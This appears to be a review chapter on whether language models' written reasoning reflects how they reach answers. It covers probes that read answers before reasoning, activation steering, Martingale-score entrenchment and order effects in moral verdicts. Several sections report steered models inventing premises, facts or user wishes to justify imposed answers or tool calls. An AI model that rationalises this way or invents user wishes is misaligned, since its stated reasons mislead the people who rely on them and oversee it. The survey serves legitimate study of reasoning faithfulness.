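In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for such early answers in five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the model then reasoned before answering yes or no. The researchers recorded the model's activation at the final colon, before it had written any reasoning. An activation is the list of numbers a model calculates for a token at each of its layers (successive stages of processing).

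They sorted 500 training questions by the answer the model eventually gave, averaged the activations in each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

Here μ(yes) is the average activation before a yes and μ(no) is the average before a no, so w points from typical "no" activations towards typical "yes" ones. For 500 new questions, Cox and colleagues measured how closely the activation at the colon aligned with w and used that to predict the answer. They shuffled which options were labelled A and B so that w could not simply represent a letter.

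The prediction score is the chance that a random question the model will answer yes ranks above a random one it will answer no. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table gives the range of scores across the five models and the average change in accuracy when the models reasoned before answering.

| Task | Prediction score | Accuracy gained by reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|
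| Is this action socially acceptable? | 0.993 to 0.998 | −0.2 |
| Does this sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.988 to 1.000 | 1.2 |
| Is this statement about sport plausible? | 0.808 to 0.961 | 9.4 |
| Does this conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.688 to 0.878 | 9.7 |

Questions about social acceptability take little reasoning. One asked whether "keeping things clean" is appropriate, which a model can judge as it reads. A logical deduction question might describe the order of three books on a shelf and ask which is leftmost, so the model has to combine several statements. Cox and colleagues conclude that models often work out the answers to logical deduction questions while they write, so there is less of an answer to detect before the writing starts.

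This explanation is probably broadly right, but it doesn't fit all the figures. Reasoning helped about as much with sport as with logic, yet answers about sport were much easier to predict. On logic, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning (from 65% to 90% accuracy) and also had the highest prediction score. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest score. Its accuracy was 62%, so many of its final answers may have been close to guesses, which would be hard to predict from anything.

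Models can change an answer even when researchers could predict it in advance. For each model and task, Cox and colleagues took 50 correctly answered questions and replaced the model's reasoning with three dots. This changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models rarely needed their own reasoning. The researchers then replaced the original reasoning with a slightly altered version that pointed to the wrong answer. This changed 10% to 38% of the answers on the social acceptability questions and 52% to 78% on the anachronism questions, even though the anachronism answers were almost perfectly predictable in advance.

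### Changing the answer and watching the reasons

To test whether w affects the answer or merely predicts it, Cox and colleagues added it to the model's activations as it wrote:

x′ = x + αw

Here x is the original activation, x′ is the altered one, and α sets the strength of the push. A positive α pushes towards yes and a negative one towards no. The researchers applied the push at every token after the prompt, using questions the model had originally answered correctly. For comparison, they also applied pushes of the same strength in random directions at right angles to w.

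In every model and task, pushing along w changed more answers than the random pushes did. But at high strengths, the random pushes still changed about half the answers, roughly what we would expect if they had left the model answering at random.

In one example, the model judged the plausibility of a statement about the footballer Lionel Messi and a free throw (a basketball shot). Without intervention, it gave a true premise and correctly judged the statement implausible. When pushed towards yes (α = 8), it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and judged the statement plausible. That conclusion would follow if the premise were true.

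Other altered answers had true premises but a conclusion that did not follow from them. Qwen 2.5 1.5B, for instance, correctly inferred that a sports car was older than a jeep and the jeep older than a wagon, but then accepted the statement that the sports car was the newest. Readers can catch this kind of error from the text alone, without the outside knowledge they would need to catch an invented premise.

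GPT-5-mini sorted the altered answers by these two faults. In a random sample of 200, it found 47 with a false premise and a valid conclusion, 40 with true premises and an invalid conclusion, and 108 with both faults. It labelled the other five as sound, but those labels must have been mistakes because every answer in the sample was wrong. Cox and colleagues argue that invented premises show that the model's reasoning ability is intact, since it has to find a falsehood that supports the new answer. That may be true of the 47, but more than half of the sample was incoherent, and incoherence became more common as the push got stronger.

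It is also hard to tell whether the reasons followed the answer. The push may have led the model to treat Messi as a basketball player, in which case the false premise produced the answer. The sports car example can't be explained this way, because the stated reasons supported the opposite answer. But the researchers were still pushing when the model wrote its final answer, so the push may have affected that answer directly. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the push just before the final answer in a later experiment.

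Invented premises are harder to spot in questions about conduct. Qwen 2.5 1.5B originally judged "telling on people" to be inappropriate. After a weak push towards yes, it wrote that telling on people is also known as whistleblowing and is generally commendable. GPT-5-mini counted the whistleblowing claim as a false premise, but many readers would consider it a reasonable description.

### Early decisions in reasoning models

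Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, may depend more on what they write. Cox and colleagues repeated their tests on one such model, GPT-OSS 20B. Its answers were harder to predict in advance on every task except anachronisms, and pushing along w changed barely more answers than the random pushes did.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, got stronger results from two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They studied the models' decisions about whether to call a tool, such as a search engine or a music player, on two sets of test questions, When2Call and BFCL. A simple classifier predicted the decision from activations just before the reasoning began, scoring above 0.90 for both models on both sets. Predictions got worse about 5% of the way into the reasoning and later recovered. The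 classifier's early prediction matched its prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time, so the models may have changed their decision in some of the other cases.

The researchers then pushed the models towards or away from calling a tool, using a difference of averages, as Cox and colleagues had done. According to the abstract, this changed between 7% and 79% of decisions. The table shows the results at the strongest setting, with reasoning turned on and 100 questions per cell.

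| Model | Questions | Changed when pushed to call a tool | Changed when pushed not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 62% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 53% | 26% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 21% | 11% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 79% | 58% |

A push of similar size derived from an unrelated true/false task changed no decisions, so the effect is not simply the result of disturbing the model.

Qwen3-4B was easier to push with reasoning on than with it off. On When2Call, a push to call a tool changed 62% of its decisions with reasoning on and 29% with it off. We would expect the opposite if the written reasoning served as a check on the early decision. However, the researchers applied the push throughout the response, so longer responses also received more of it.

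In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. The unaltered model said it could not play music. The altered model also noted that the tool only adjusted the volume, but then decided the right action was to set the volume to 100.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the altered responses with the originals. They agreed on how to classify 161 cases in which a push had produced a tool call. In 108 of these, the altered model had invented facts, settings or user wishes. In another 48, it had noted an obstacle but dismissed it for a weak reason, as with the volume control. The judges also agreed on 88 cases in which a push away from tools had changed the outcome. Only four of these involved invention, and in most of the others the model hesitated at length or wavered between the two actions.

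This difference probably has a lot to do with what each decision requires. A model has to fill in a tool's settings to call it, so if the user's request doesn't support the call, the model almost has to make something up. If it declines to call the tool, it can just ask for more information. Similarly, a model that wrongly answered "not prime" needed factors to support that answer. How often a model invents support is therefore a poor measure of how strongly it tends to rationalise, unless both answers are equally easy to defend honestly.

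The models whose answers the researchers managed to change in these two studies all had 9 billion parameters or fewer, except GPT-OSS 20B, where the method barely worked. The results show that an imposed decision can shape the reasons small models give, but not how often a model's own decision does so when nobody interferes.

### When a readable answer is not a decision

A classifier that appears to detect a model's decision may instead be detecting preparation for the next word. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, used puzzles in which a model considers several named candidates before it settles on one. Just before Qwen3.5-4B first mentioned a wrong candidate, one classifier identified that candidate 97% of the time. A second classifier, trained to predict the final answer from the same activations, was right only 22% of the time, compared with 19%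 by chance. The final answer became easy to read (86%) only one token before the model wrote it in its conclusion.

This objection applies less to Cox and colleagues, who took their readings before the reasoning started, though the activations might still partly reflect the first sentence the model was about to write. Han and colleagues also found the opposite result in a test where Qwen3-8B reasoned about general-knowledge questions. Its final answer was easier to read from its activations than the next option it would mention. Their two tests used different models, tasks and types of classifier, so it is unclear which difference reversed the result.

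The text of a question can also be enough to predict the model's answer. One of the anachronism questions has a man speaking into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima, and any program that detects the anachronism could predict the answer. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that can decline to act, checks for this by measuring how well the text alone predicts the decision. The text alone scored 0.63, while activations scored only 0.64 to 0.68 through the first three quarters of the reasoning, then 0.98 at its end. These scores give no sign that the model in that study decided first and reasoned afterwards.

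### Early answers that are correct

A native speaker can often hear that a sentence is ungrammatical before finding the rule it breaks, and the judgment is no less reliable because it came first. The same can be true of a model. The five models that Cox and colleagues tested were as accurate on questions of social acceptability without reasoning as with it, so working out such an answer again from scratch would waste computation.

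Keeping an early answer can be reasonable even when the model's reasoning points the other way. Suppose that on yes/no questions a model's early answers are right 90% of the time and its written reasoning is right 80% of the time, with unrelated errors. Out of 100 questions, only the early answer is right on 18 and only the reasoning is right on 8, so the early answer is right in 69% of disagreements. But a model that relies on its early answers more than their accuracy justifies will discard good reasoning or invent a premise to avoid its conclusion.

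In large reasoning models, how early the answer appears depends on the difficulty of the question. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. On general-knowledge questions that mostly require recall, a classifier could read the final answer from the models' activations almost from the start, long before another model could predict it from the written reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, the classifier and the other model both began near chance and improved gradually, at almost the same rate for DeepSeek-R1.

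Boppana and colleagues also stopped the models once the classifier was confident of the answer. This cut the text by up to 80% on the general-knowledge questions and 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy, which means that much of the reasoning on the easier questions was unnecessary. The models sometimes backtracked or expressed sudden realisations, but almost only in responses where the classifier's output also shifted a great deal. This suggests that these passages reflect real uncertainty, though the results were mixed on whether they occurred at the same point in a response as the shifts.

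## Drift towards the starting opinion during long reasoning

A model that often writes reasons for an answer it already favours may grow more confident in that answer as it writes. Belief entrenchment is a systematic tendency for beliefs to move further in the direction they already lean. A single piece of reasoning can't reveal it, because a model that leans towards yes and becomes more confident may have found a good argument. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) therefore looks for a pattern across many questions.

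### The martingale property

Suppose a juror is 70% sure that a defendant is guilty and expects to be 80% sure after a night's thought. If she really expects that, she should be 80% sure now. A rational reasoner cannot predict the direction of its own next change of belief, because it would already have made any change it could foresee. This is the martingale property:

E[Δb | b = p] = 0, for every p

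Here b is the current belief, Δb is the next change in it, and E is the average. The rule allows large changes, and a rise can even be more likely than a fall if the fall would be correspondingly larger. For example, the juror's belief could have a two-thirds chance of rising to 90% and a one-third chance of falling to 30%, since the average is still 70%.

To turn this into a score, He and colleagues plot the change in belief against the starting belief for many cases and fit a straight line:

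Δb = M·b + c + random error

The slope, M, is the Martingale Score. For n cases it equals

M = Σ(Δbᵢ − mean Δb)(bᵢ − mean b) / Σ(bᵢ − mean b)²

A rational reasoner should score about zero. A positive score means that high and low beliefs tend to move further apart, and a negative score means that they tend to move closer together.

If the score is 0.10 per step of reasoning and the line crosses zero at 0.5, a belief of 0.70 first rises by a tenth of its distance from 0.5, which takes it to 0.72. The next rise is slightly larger because the belief is now further from 0.5, and after five steps the belief is about 0.82. A belief of 0.30 falls to about 0.18 over the same five steps. This can't continue indefinitely, because ten steps would take the first belief past 1.

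The centre need not be 0.5, and the score does not depend on where it is. If the line crossed zero at 0.3, a belief of 0.40 would rise towards 0.5, becoming less decided, and the score would still be positive. A model that raised every belief by 0.05 would score zero, even though its changes would be perfectly predictable. The score therefore measures one kind of predictable change, which matches entrenchment only if the centre is near 0.5, the point of indecision.

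### Scores on forecasts, opinions and paper reviews

He and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek's R1 and V3, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Maverick on three kinds of question. The models forecast events from the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket. They judged opinions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post their views and invite counterarguments. They also decided whether a machine learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews from the site OpenReview.

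The models reasoned either in a chain of thought or in a debate between two copies of the same model taking opposite sides. They had no system prompt, a critical-thinking prompt that told them to consider that they might be wrong, or a one-sided prompt that told them to argue only for their existing belief. GPT-4o then read the reasoning and estimated the probability of a "yes" after each step.

Of the 54 chain-of-thought scores, 51 were positive, and 48 of those were significantly positive. The mean score was 0.103 for ChangeMyView and 0.037 for forecasting. If the lines are centred on 0.5, a belief of 0.70 would rise in five steps to about 0.83 on a ChangeMyView question and 0.74 on a forecast. The table averages the published scores over the six models.

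| Questions | Chain of thought, no prompt | Chain of thought, critical-thinking prompt | Chain of thought, one-sided prompt | Debate, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.031 | 0.018 | 0.062 | −0.010 |
| ChangeMyView | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.112 | 0.072 |
| OpenReview | 0.086 | 0.087 | −0.002 | 0.143 |

Nearly all of the critical-thinking prompt's apparent improvement in forecasting comes from Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose score fell from 0.076 to 0.007. Scores fell in two other models and rose in three, and without Gemini the average barely changes (0.022 to 0.021). On ChangeMyView and OpenReview, the prompt made almost no difference to the average. Telling a model to doubt itself therefore seems to do little to reduce the drift, at least in these models.

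Debate did better than chain of thought on forecasts, where none of its 18 scores differed significantly from zero, and somewhat better on ChangeMyView. He et al. conclude that debate reduces entrenchment, but on OpenReview debate had the higher average score. The comparison is also uncertain because the scores are per step, and a turn in a debate probably contains more argument than a paragraph of a chain of thought.

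The one-sided prompt can be used to check the score itself, because a model told to argue only for its existing belief should become more entrenched. On forecasts the score doubled, but on OpenReview three of the six models had negative scores under this prompt, including −0.149 for DeepSeek V3. The score is not reliable on OpenReview, because it falls when experimenters deliberately induce the entrenchment it is meant to measure. The paper reports an OpenReview average of 0.086, which matches its table of scores only if the minus signs are dropped. With the signs, the average is 0.057.

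DeepSeek R1 was significantly less entrenched than the other five models. It was the only one whose developer had trained it to reason at length, but one model is too few to tell whether that training caused the difference.

### Entrenchment and accuracy

The outcomes of forecast events eventually become known, so He and colleagues could compare the Martingale Score with accuracy. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25. Combinations of model and prompt with Martingale Scores further from zero had worse Brier scores. For chain-of-thought forecasts, the fitted line gave a Brier score slightly below 0.25 at a Martingale Score of zero and above 0.25 at a Martingale Score of 0.04.

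The paper says that this demonstrates causality, which is too strong. The one-sided prompt could have raised the Martingale Score and separately made the forecasts worse, for example by keeping relevant facts out of the reasoning. Some of the regressions control for the prompt, the model or the type of reasoning, which reduces this concern but still shows only a correlation. On OpenReview, He and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish the score's link with accuracy. They also found that, on average, beliefs moved slightly closer to the truth during reasoning, so a positive score does not mean that a model would have done better without reasoning.

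### Other ways to get a positive score

A model that hedges at first and states its full confidence later would get a positive score even if its opinion never changed. Suppose its confidence in an answer is 0.80 throughout, but its opening paragraph ("There are considerations on both sides") reads like 0.60, and its wording reaches 0.80 after ten steps. The apparent distance from 0.5 would triple, and if it grew at a steady rate, the score would be about 0.12 per step, more than the ChangeMyView average. This is a serious possibility because essays about contested opinions often open cautiously and end with a verdict, and models sometimes have an answer before their reasoning starts. Measuring the model's internal activity at each step would help distinguish a change of belief from a change of tone.

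The way GPT-4o made its ratings could also produce a positive score. It received all the steps at once, with instructions to give its own assessment as an independent observer and to base each rating only on the current and earlier steps. It could therefore see the conclusion when it rated the opening. For example, a model might start many questions at 0.50 and be equally likely to end at 0.70 or 0.30. If seeing the ending pulls GPT-4o's opening rating toward it, to 0.55 or 0.45, that rating predicts the direction of the change, although the model's actual belief did not. He and colleagues compared GPT-4o with other judges, including two people, and found correlations between 0.72 and 0.88. But the human judges received the same task, so their ratings could share this bias. Showing the judge one step at a time would avoid it.

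Random error in the ratings pushes the score down. If the judge happens to rate a steady belief of 0.60 as 0.70, and gets the next step right, the belief appears to fall by 0.10 from a high start. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, worked out the size of this bias. If w is the share of the variance in the ratings that comes from random error, their formula can be rewritten as:

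measured score = (1 − w)M − w

In their simulation, noise alone gave a perfectly rational reasoner a measured score of −0.035. Their correction compares each change with the rating from one step earlier, whose error is unrelated to the errors in the change. This brought the score to 0.002.

On this account, the language models' positive scores would have been higher with perfect ratings. The bias also weakens the comparison between value questions and forecasts. If random error made up 6% of the variance in the forecasting ratings and none in the ChangeMyView ratings, a true score of 0.103 in both would produce the published averages of 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for ChangeMyView. Nobody knows how large the errors were. The bias may have been small, because the formula assumes that errors are independent. A judge that rates a whole argument at once may make the same error throughout,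 and a constant error cancels out when one rating is subtracted from another.

### Bayes' rule without new evidence

He and colleagues gave the models no new information once they had started to reason. Bayes' rule describes how to respond to evidence, and it assumes an ideal reasoner that has already drawn every conclusion that follows from what it knows. Thinking alone would not change such a reasoner's beliefs. Real reasoners do learn by thinking, for example when they multiply two large numbers, but the argument about the juror still applies to them. If they can foresee what they will believe after an hour's thought, they can adopt that belief now.

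But a predictable change may be an improvement. Suppose that when a model starts with a 0.70 probability of yes, the answer turns out to be yes 82% of the time. Moving to 0.82 then corrects an underconfident starting belief. The Martingale Score would be just as positive if 0.70 had been right and reasoning had made the model overconfident. A positive score therefore shows that there is an error, but not whether it is in the starting belief or the final one.

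For forecasts, the Brier scores suggest that the growing confidence was mostly undeserved. There is no such check for ChangeMyView, where the chain-of-thought scores were highest on average. The meaning of a belief of 0.70 is also unclear there, because the judge had to give the probability that an opinion would be "resolved" one way, and nothing will resolve it. The number probably reflects how strongly the text supports the opinion, and that support can reasonably grow as a writer sets out the case. The evidence that models' writing about value questions becomes more one-sided is therefore stronger than the evidence that this is irrational.

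### What happens when evidence arrives

Models often make the opposite mistake when they receive new data. Akke and colleagues had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 search for the best protein, molecule or chemical reaction. In each round, the model proposed a batch of experiments and received the results. GPT-5-mini used the model's reasoning to estimate how likely the model thought each ingredient was to belong to the best combination.

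Even after the correction for noise, the scores were negative in every round, whether the prompt used real chemical names or replaced them with unrelated words such as "Lamborghini" and "birch". The models' beliefs moved about three times as much after the first batch of results as after later ones. The models were overreacting to new data, much as models in the two-turn experiment did to an adviser who disagreed. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) reports the same overreaction in Qwen3-32B, which revised its forecasts of a series of numbers too far after each new value.

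These models are mostly newer than the ones He and colleagues tested, which might account for some of the difference. A more likely reason is that models are influenced too much by whatever text is in the context window. Akke and colleagues found that models proposed experiments close to the ones already listed in the prompt, and that deleting the list made them explore more widely. The same tendency would strengthen a model's first opinion when the window fills with its own arguments, and override that opinion when the window fills with results.

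In a small test, *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) had Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images, reason and answer several times with only its own earlier reasoning and answers visible. After one round, the probability it gave its answer rose close to 1, but its accuracy did not improve. Some of that rise may come from the model repeating its earlier answer rather than believing it more strongly, as with the visible answers in the two-turn experiment.

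However, in the courtroom game in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, models discounted weak evidence that arrived late and contradicted stronger evidence they had already seen. How much a model changes its opinion seems to depend on the order and strength of the evidence, as well as on whether there is any.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

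Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, propose that the first few words of a chain of thought act as a hypothesis and make words that agree with it more likely, so confidence rises with length while accuracy stays the same. Their experiment provides little evidence for this. They tested mainly Llama 3.1 8B, on 47 trick questions. The calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy, measured separately at each level of confidence) fell from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.015 with the heaviest. The paper also reports that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 0.25 at every length of reasoning, which is incompatible with calibration errors that small.

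A larger experiment found no clear benefit or harm from longer reasoning. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) gave seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen a set of judgment questions designed to reveal cognitive biases, with reasoning limits ranging from zero to 8,192 tokens. No model became reliably less biased as it reasoned more, and no family's reasoning model was less biased than its non-reasoning counterpart.

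In *Failing to Falsify* (2026), however, recent models with longer reasoning showed less confirmation bias. The models had to discover a hidden rule by proposing tests, and biased models mostly proposed tests that fitted their current guess. This result is compatible with the previous one because a test can provide outside evidence against a guess, while longer reasoning about a fixed question adds no such evidence. Neither experiment measured the Martingale Score, so it is still unknown whether current reasoning models drift as the 2024 and 2025 models did.

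### Making repeated answers consistent

*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, June 2026) applies the martingale property in a different way and tries to train a model not to violate it. It builds on *Are Large Language Models Bayesian?*, which used the property to test how models learn from examples in a prompt. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B to write a long list of answers to a single multiple-choice question. Each answer was supposed to be a fresh random draw from the model's own probabilities, so a model that was 70% sure of B should write B about 70% of the time.

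At any point in the list, Kim and colleagues could calculate the exact probability of each option for the next entry. If the martingale property holds, that probability should equal the same option's average probability for a later entry. But the probabilities drifted over roughly the first five entries and then settled.

This test has some advantages over the Martingale Score. It needs no judge, so hedged wording can't affect it, and it follows one question at a time rather than fitting a line across many. But the models do no reasoning between entries, and the test measures the size of the drift but not its direction. A model that moved away from its first answer would look just as inconsistent as one that became more attached to it, so the results are not evidence of entrenchment.

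Kim and colleagues tried two remedies. The simpler one, called answer seeding, asks the model the question in the ordinary way up to five times, in separate conversations, and puts those answers in the prompt as the start of the list. The other is extra training that makes the probabilities for early entries match those for later ones. It minimises

L = average of H(p_later, p_earlier)

where H, the cross-entropy, is a penalty that is smallest when the early probabilities equal the later ones. The training treats the later probabilities as a fixed target, so only the early ones are pushed to change.

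Both remedies reduced the drift, and combining them reduced it most. The table shows accuracy and calibration error for Llama 3.1 8B. The trained model's figures come from the probabilities for its next answer, without a long list.

| Method | Common sense | School science | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary answer | 78.0% / 0.107 | 80.5% / 0.125 | 61.2% / 0.246 |
| List, no seeds | 50.0% / 0.127 | 62.6% / 0.162 | 46.0% / 0.176 |
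| List, five seeds | 78.0% / 0.197 | 80.7% / 0.126 | 61.2% / 0.128 |
| Extra training, five seeds | 77.0% / 0.067 | 80.5% / 0.085 | 62.2% / 0.157 |

Compared with one ordinary answer, training and seeds together left accuracy about the same and lowered calibration error on all three tests. The improvements for OLMo 3 7B were smaller. Each test had only 100 to 200 questions, so differences of a few hundredths may be due to chance. Seeding alone made calibration considerably worse on the common-sense questions while reducing drift. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that consistent beliefs need not be well calibrated.

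Kim and colleagues suggest that the settled probabilities are the model's true belief, which the early entries fail to express. The accuracy figures are evidence against this. Without seeds, the list settled on answers that were right only 50% of the time on common-sense questions, compared with 78% when the same model was asked once. The unusual instruction to write a list seems to have caused much of this drop, and the seeds may help mainly by steering the model back towards its ordinary answers. Kim and colleagues present the training as a way to do without seeds, but they report the trained model's accuracy only with seeds.

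Kim and colleagues also began to study longer reasoning by having OLMo 3.1 32B write a series of worked solutions to mathematics and science problems. The model's internal representations of the solutions shifted early in the series and then settled, but this does not show whether its confidence in an answer changed.

Using this training against entrenchment risks making the model overconfident from the start. If a model starts at 0.70 and moves to 0.82 through its own reasoning, training its early beliefs to match its later ones would teach it to start at 0.82. Its Martingale Score would fall to zero, but its final belief would be just as overconfident as before.

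## Moral verdicts given before or after the explanation

Models drifted most strongly towards their starting opinion on contested opinions from ChangeMyView, where no later event shows who was right. No later event settles everyday moral dilemmas either, so an experimenter can't prove that a model's verdict on a family quarrel is wrong. The experimenter can still test whether the verdict changes when the model has to explain first. Suppose a model blames the narrator when it must give its verdict first, and blames nobody when it must explain first. The explanation it gives after blaming the narrator then defends a verdict it would not have reached by explaining first.

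### The Reddit dilemmas

The main evidence comes from *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), which used 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum Am I the Asshole. People there describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers answer with one of five verdicts: the poster is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or the post doesn't give enough information to judge.

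GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judged every post. The standard format asked for a verdict and then a one-paragraph explanation. To compare formats, the researchers took 1,200 texts, of which 100 were original posts and the rest were versions that another model had edited. They balanced the sample so that GPT-4.1 had given each of the first four verdicts equally often. The models then judged these texts in three other formats:

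- the explanation first and then the verdict
- the verdict first, but with the instructions in the system prompt
- the story alone with no instructions, after which GPT-4.1-mini worked out what verdict the reply implied

In the standard format, the model writes its explanation with the verdict already in its context window, so the verdict can shape the explanation but not the reverse. Asking for the explanation first lets it shape the verdict instead. If the verdict is the same in both orders, the model had probably settled it while reading the question, as small models seem to do with simple questions of social acceptability. If the verdict changes, the model's reasons can affect it when they come first.

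This only partly tests commitment, because a model can take a side in the first sentence of its explanation, and the models never gave a second verdict that the first could have influenced. Still, models seldom seem to reason their way out of a verdict they have already written. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) studied models choosing the better of two responses, which is not a moral task. These models opened with one choice and ended with the other on at most 5.5% of pairs.

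### How many verdicts changed

Asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts on the 100 original posts. The table compares this with the effect of moving the instructions, and with the share of posts on which three identical runs did not all give the same verdict.

| Model | Three identical runs disagreed | Changed with explanation first | Changed with instructions in system prompt |
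|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 21% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 13% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 27% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 30% | 21% |
| Average | 8.3% | 22.8% | 22.5% |

The 8.3% is an imperfect baseline. It comes from the full collection, where over half of the verdicts blamed the other party, by far the most stable verdict. The balanced sample has many more posts where GPT-4.1 blamed everyone or no one, and those verdicts change easily, so repetition alone might have changed more than 8.3% of verdicts in this sample. On the other hand, the 8.3% comes from three runs, which have more chances to disagree than two, and this makes the baseline too high. Order very probably has some effect, most clearly in GPT-4.1, but the gap between 22.8% and 8.3% measures it only roughly.

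When models explained first, they more often divided the blame equally, by faulting everyone or no one (20.5% of verdicts, up from 15.2%), as we would expect if setting out both sides makes it harder to condemn only one. Verdicts against a single party fell from 71.0% to 67.2%, but this leaves about one verdict in eight unaccounted for in each format. Abstentions can't explain the gap, since models declined to judge in only 0.2% of cases when explaining first. The equal-blame figures may include only verdicts that faulted everyone or only those that faulted no one, in which case the total shift toward equal blame is nearer four points than five. Either way, the shift is small compared with the 22.8% of verdicts that changed, so most of the changes must have cancelled out or not involved shared blame.

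### Order or format

The last column of the table shows the main problem with explaining these results by commitment. Moving the instructions to the system prompt changed almost exactly as many verdicts as changing the order did, even though the verdict still came first. The effect of order may therefore be just one example of the models' sensitivity to format. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe the moved instructions as identical, but their printed system prompt defines the verdicts more briefly, so the wording may also have changed some verdicts.

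The averages are equal largely because of GPT-4.1. In the other three models, changing the order altered 70 of 300 verdicts and moving the instructions altered 51. Order may therefore have an effect beyond that of format, but with 100 posts per model, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The direction of the changes gives a little evidence about their cause. One-sided verdicts became less common when the explanation came first and more common (78.8%) when the instructions moved, so the new order did not simply scatter verdicts as any disturbance would. But moving the instructions shifted the mix of verdicts about twice as far, so a format change can evidently push verdicts in one direction without changing what the model commits to first.

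Across all 1,200 texts, there were 940 cases in which models blamed the narrator in the standard format but cleared them in one of the two alternative formats, and 295 cases of the opposite. The paper does not separate the two alternative formats here, so we can't tell how much of this leniency comes from explaining first. Models were even more lenient when they received only the story, blaming the narrator alone in 9.2% of replies, compared with 38.2% in the standard format, and giving no verdict in 21.0%. GPT-4.1-mini agreed with human raters on a reply's exact category only about half the time, but it was much better at identifying whether the reply blamed the narrator at all.

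The shift was more consistent in a second comparison. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave models 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes can spare only one of two groups. On a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group, models averaged 0.641 when they decided first and 0.792 when they reasoned first. The increase was between 0.14 and 0.17 whether the dilemma concerned age, gender, social status or fitness. A shift this steady is harder to attribute to arbitrary sensitivity to format, though the study did not control for format or the amount of writing.

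The stated reasons changed as well. Models that had already given a verdict appealed more to consequences and less to duties, even though they saved fewer people. This looks like rationalisation but may not be, because the researchers' list of consequentialist reasons includes a person's future contribution to society. That could be the real reason a model saves one doctor over five criminals.

*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) includes a control that both studies lack. Before choosing an action, models either thought about what was at stake or did a non-moral task of the same length. Under pressure to break a norm, OLMo-3 broke it 72% as often after moral thinking as after the other task, and Llama-3.1 30% as often. The content of moral reasoning can therefore change a model's choice, beyond any effect of writing more text first. This makes it more plausible that the content of the models'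 explanations changed some of the Reddit verdicts.

*When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) tested a similar change of order in people. Participants assessed specific features of a situation either before or after judging it, and the study found no significant difference in any of 25 scenarios. Perhaps people had already weighed those features in order to judge. But answering set questions differs from writing an explanation. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) also treats it as an open question whether moral judgments depend more on the prompt in models than in people.

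### Reasoning models and rechecking

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested four reasoning models on the 1,200 texts. The table shows how often each gave the same verdict in the standard format, with the explanation first, and with the instructions in the system prompt.

| Reasoning model | Same verdict in all three | Comparison model | Same verdict in all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 69.2% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.8% |
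| DeepSeek R1 | 61.3% | DeepSeek V3 | 58.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 64.0% | Qwen2.5-72B | 59.6% |
| o3-mini | 78.4% | GPT-4.1 | 58.9% |

Only the first two rows compare versions of the same underlying model, and in those rows reasoning added 1.4 and 2.7 points. The much larger gain for o3-mini may have little to do with reasoning, since o3-mini and GPT-4.1 differ in other ways.

These small gains count against the commitment explanation. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before giving either the verdict or the explanation, so no format forces it to answer before it has reasoned. If the standard format caused instability by forcing an early answer, most of that instability should have disappeared. But the figures combine the effects of order and of moving the instructions, and these models often took a side early in their reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged that in 58.3% of the chains of thought,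 the model leaned towards a verdict in the first third of its analysis, before properly considering both parties.

Verdicts were less stable when models visibly rechecked them, for example by asking "am I being too harsh?" When a model rechecked in all three formats, its verdicts agreed across them 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when it never rechecked. This could be because closely balanced dilemmas give a model more to reconsider and also make its verdict easier to change. The difference therefore doesn't show that rechecking itself makes verdicts less stable.

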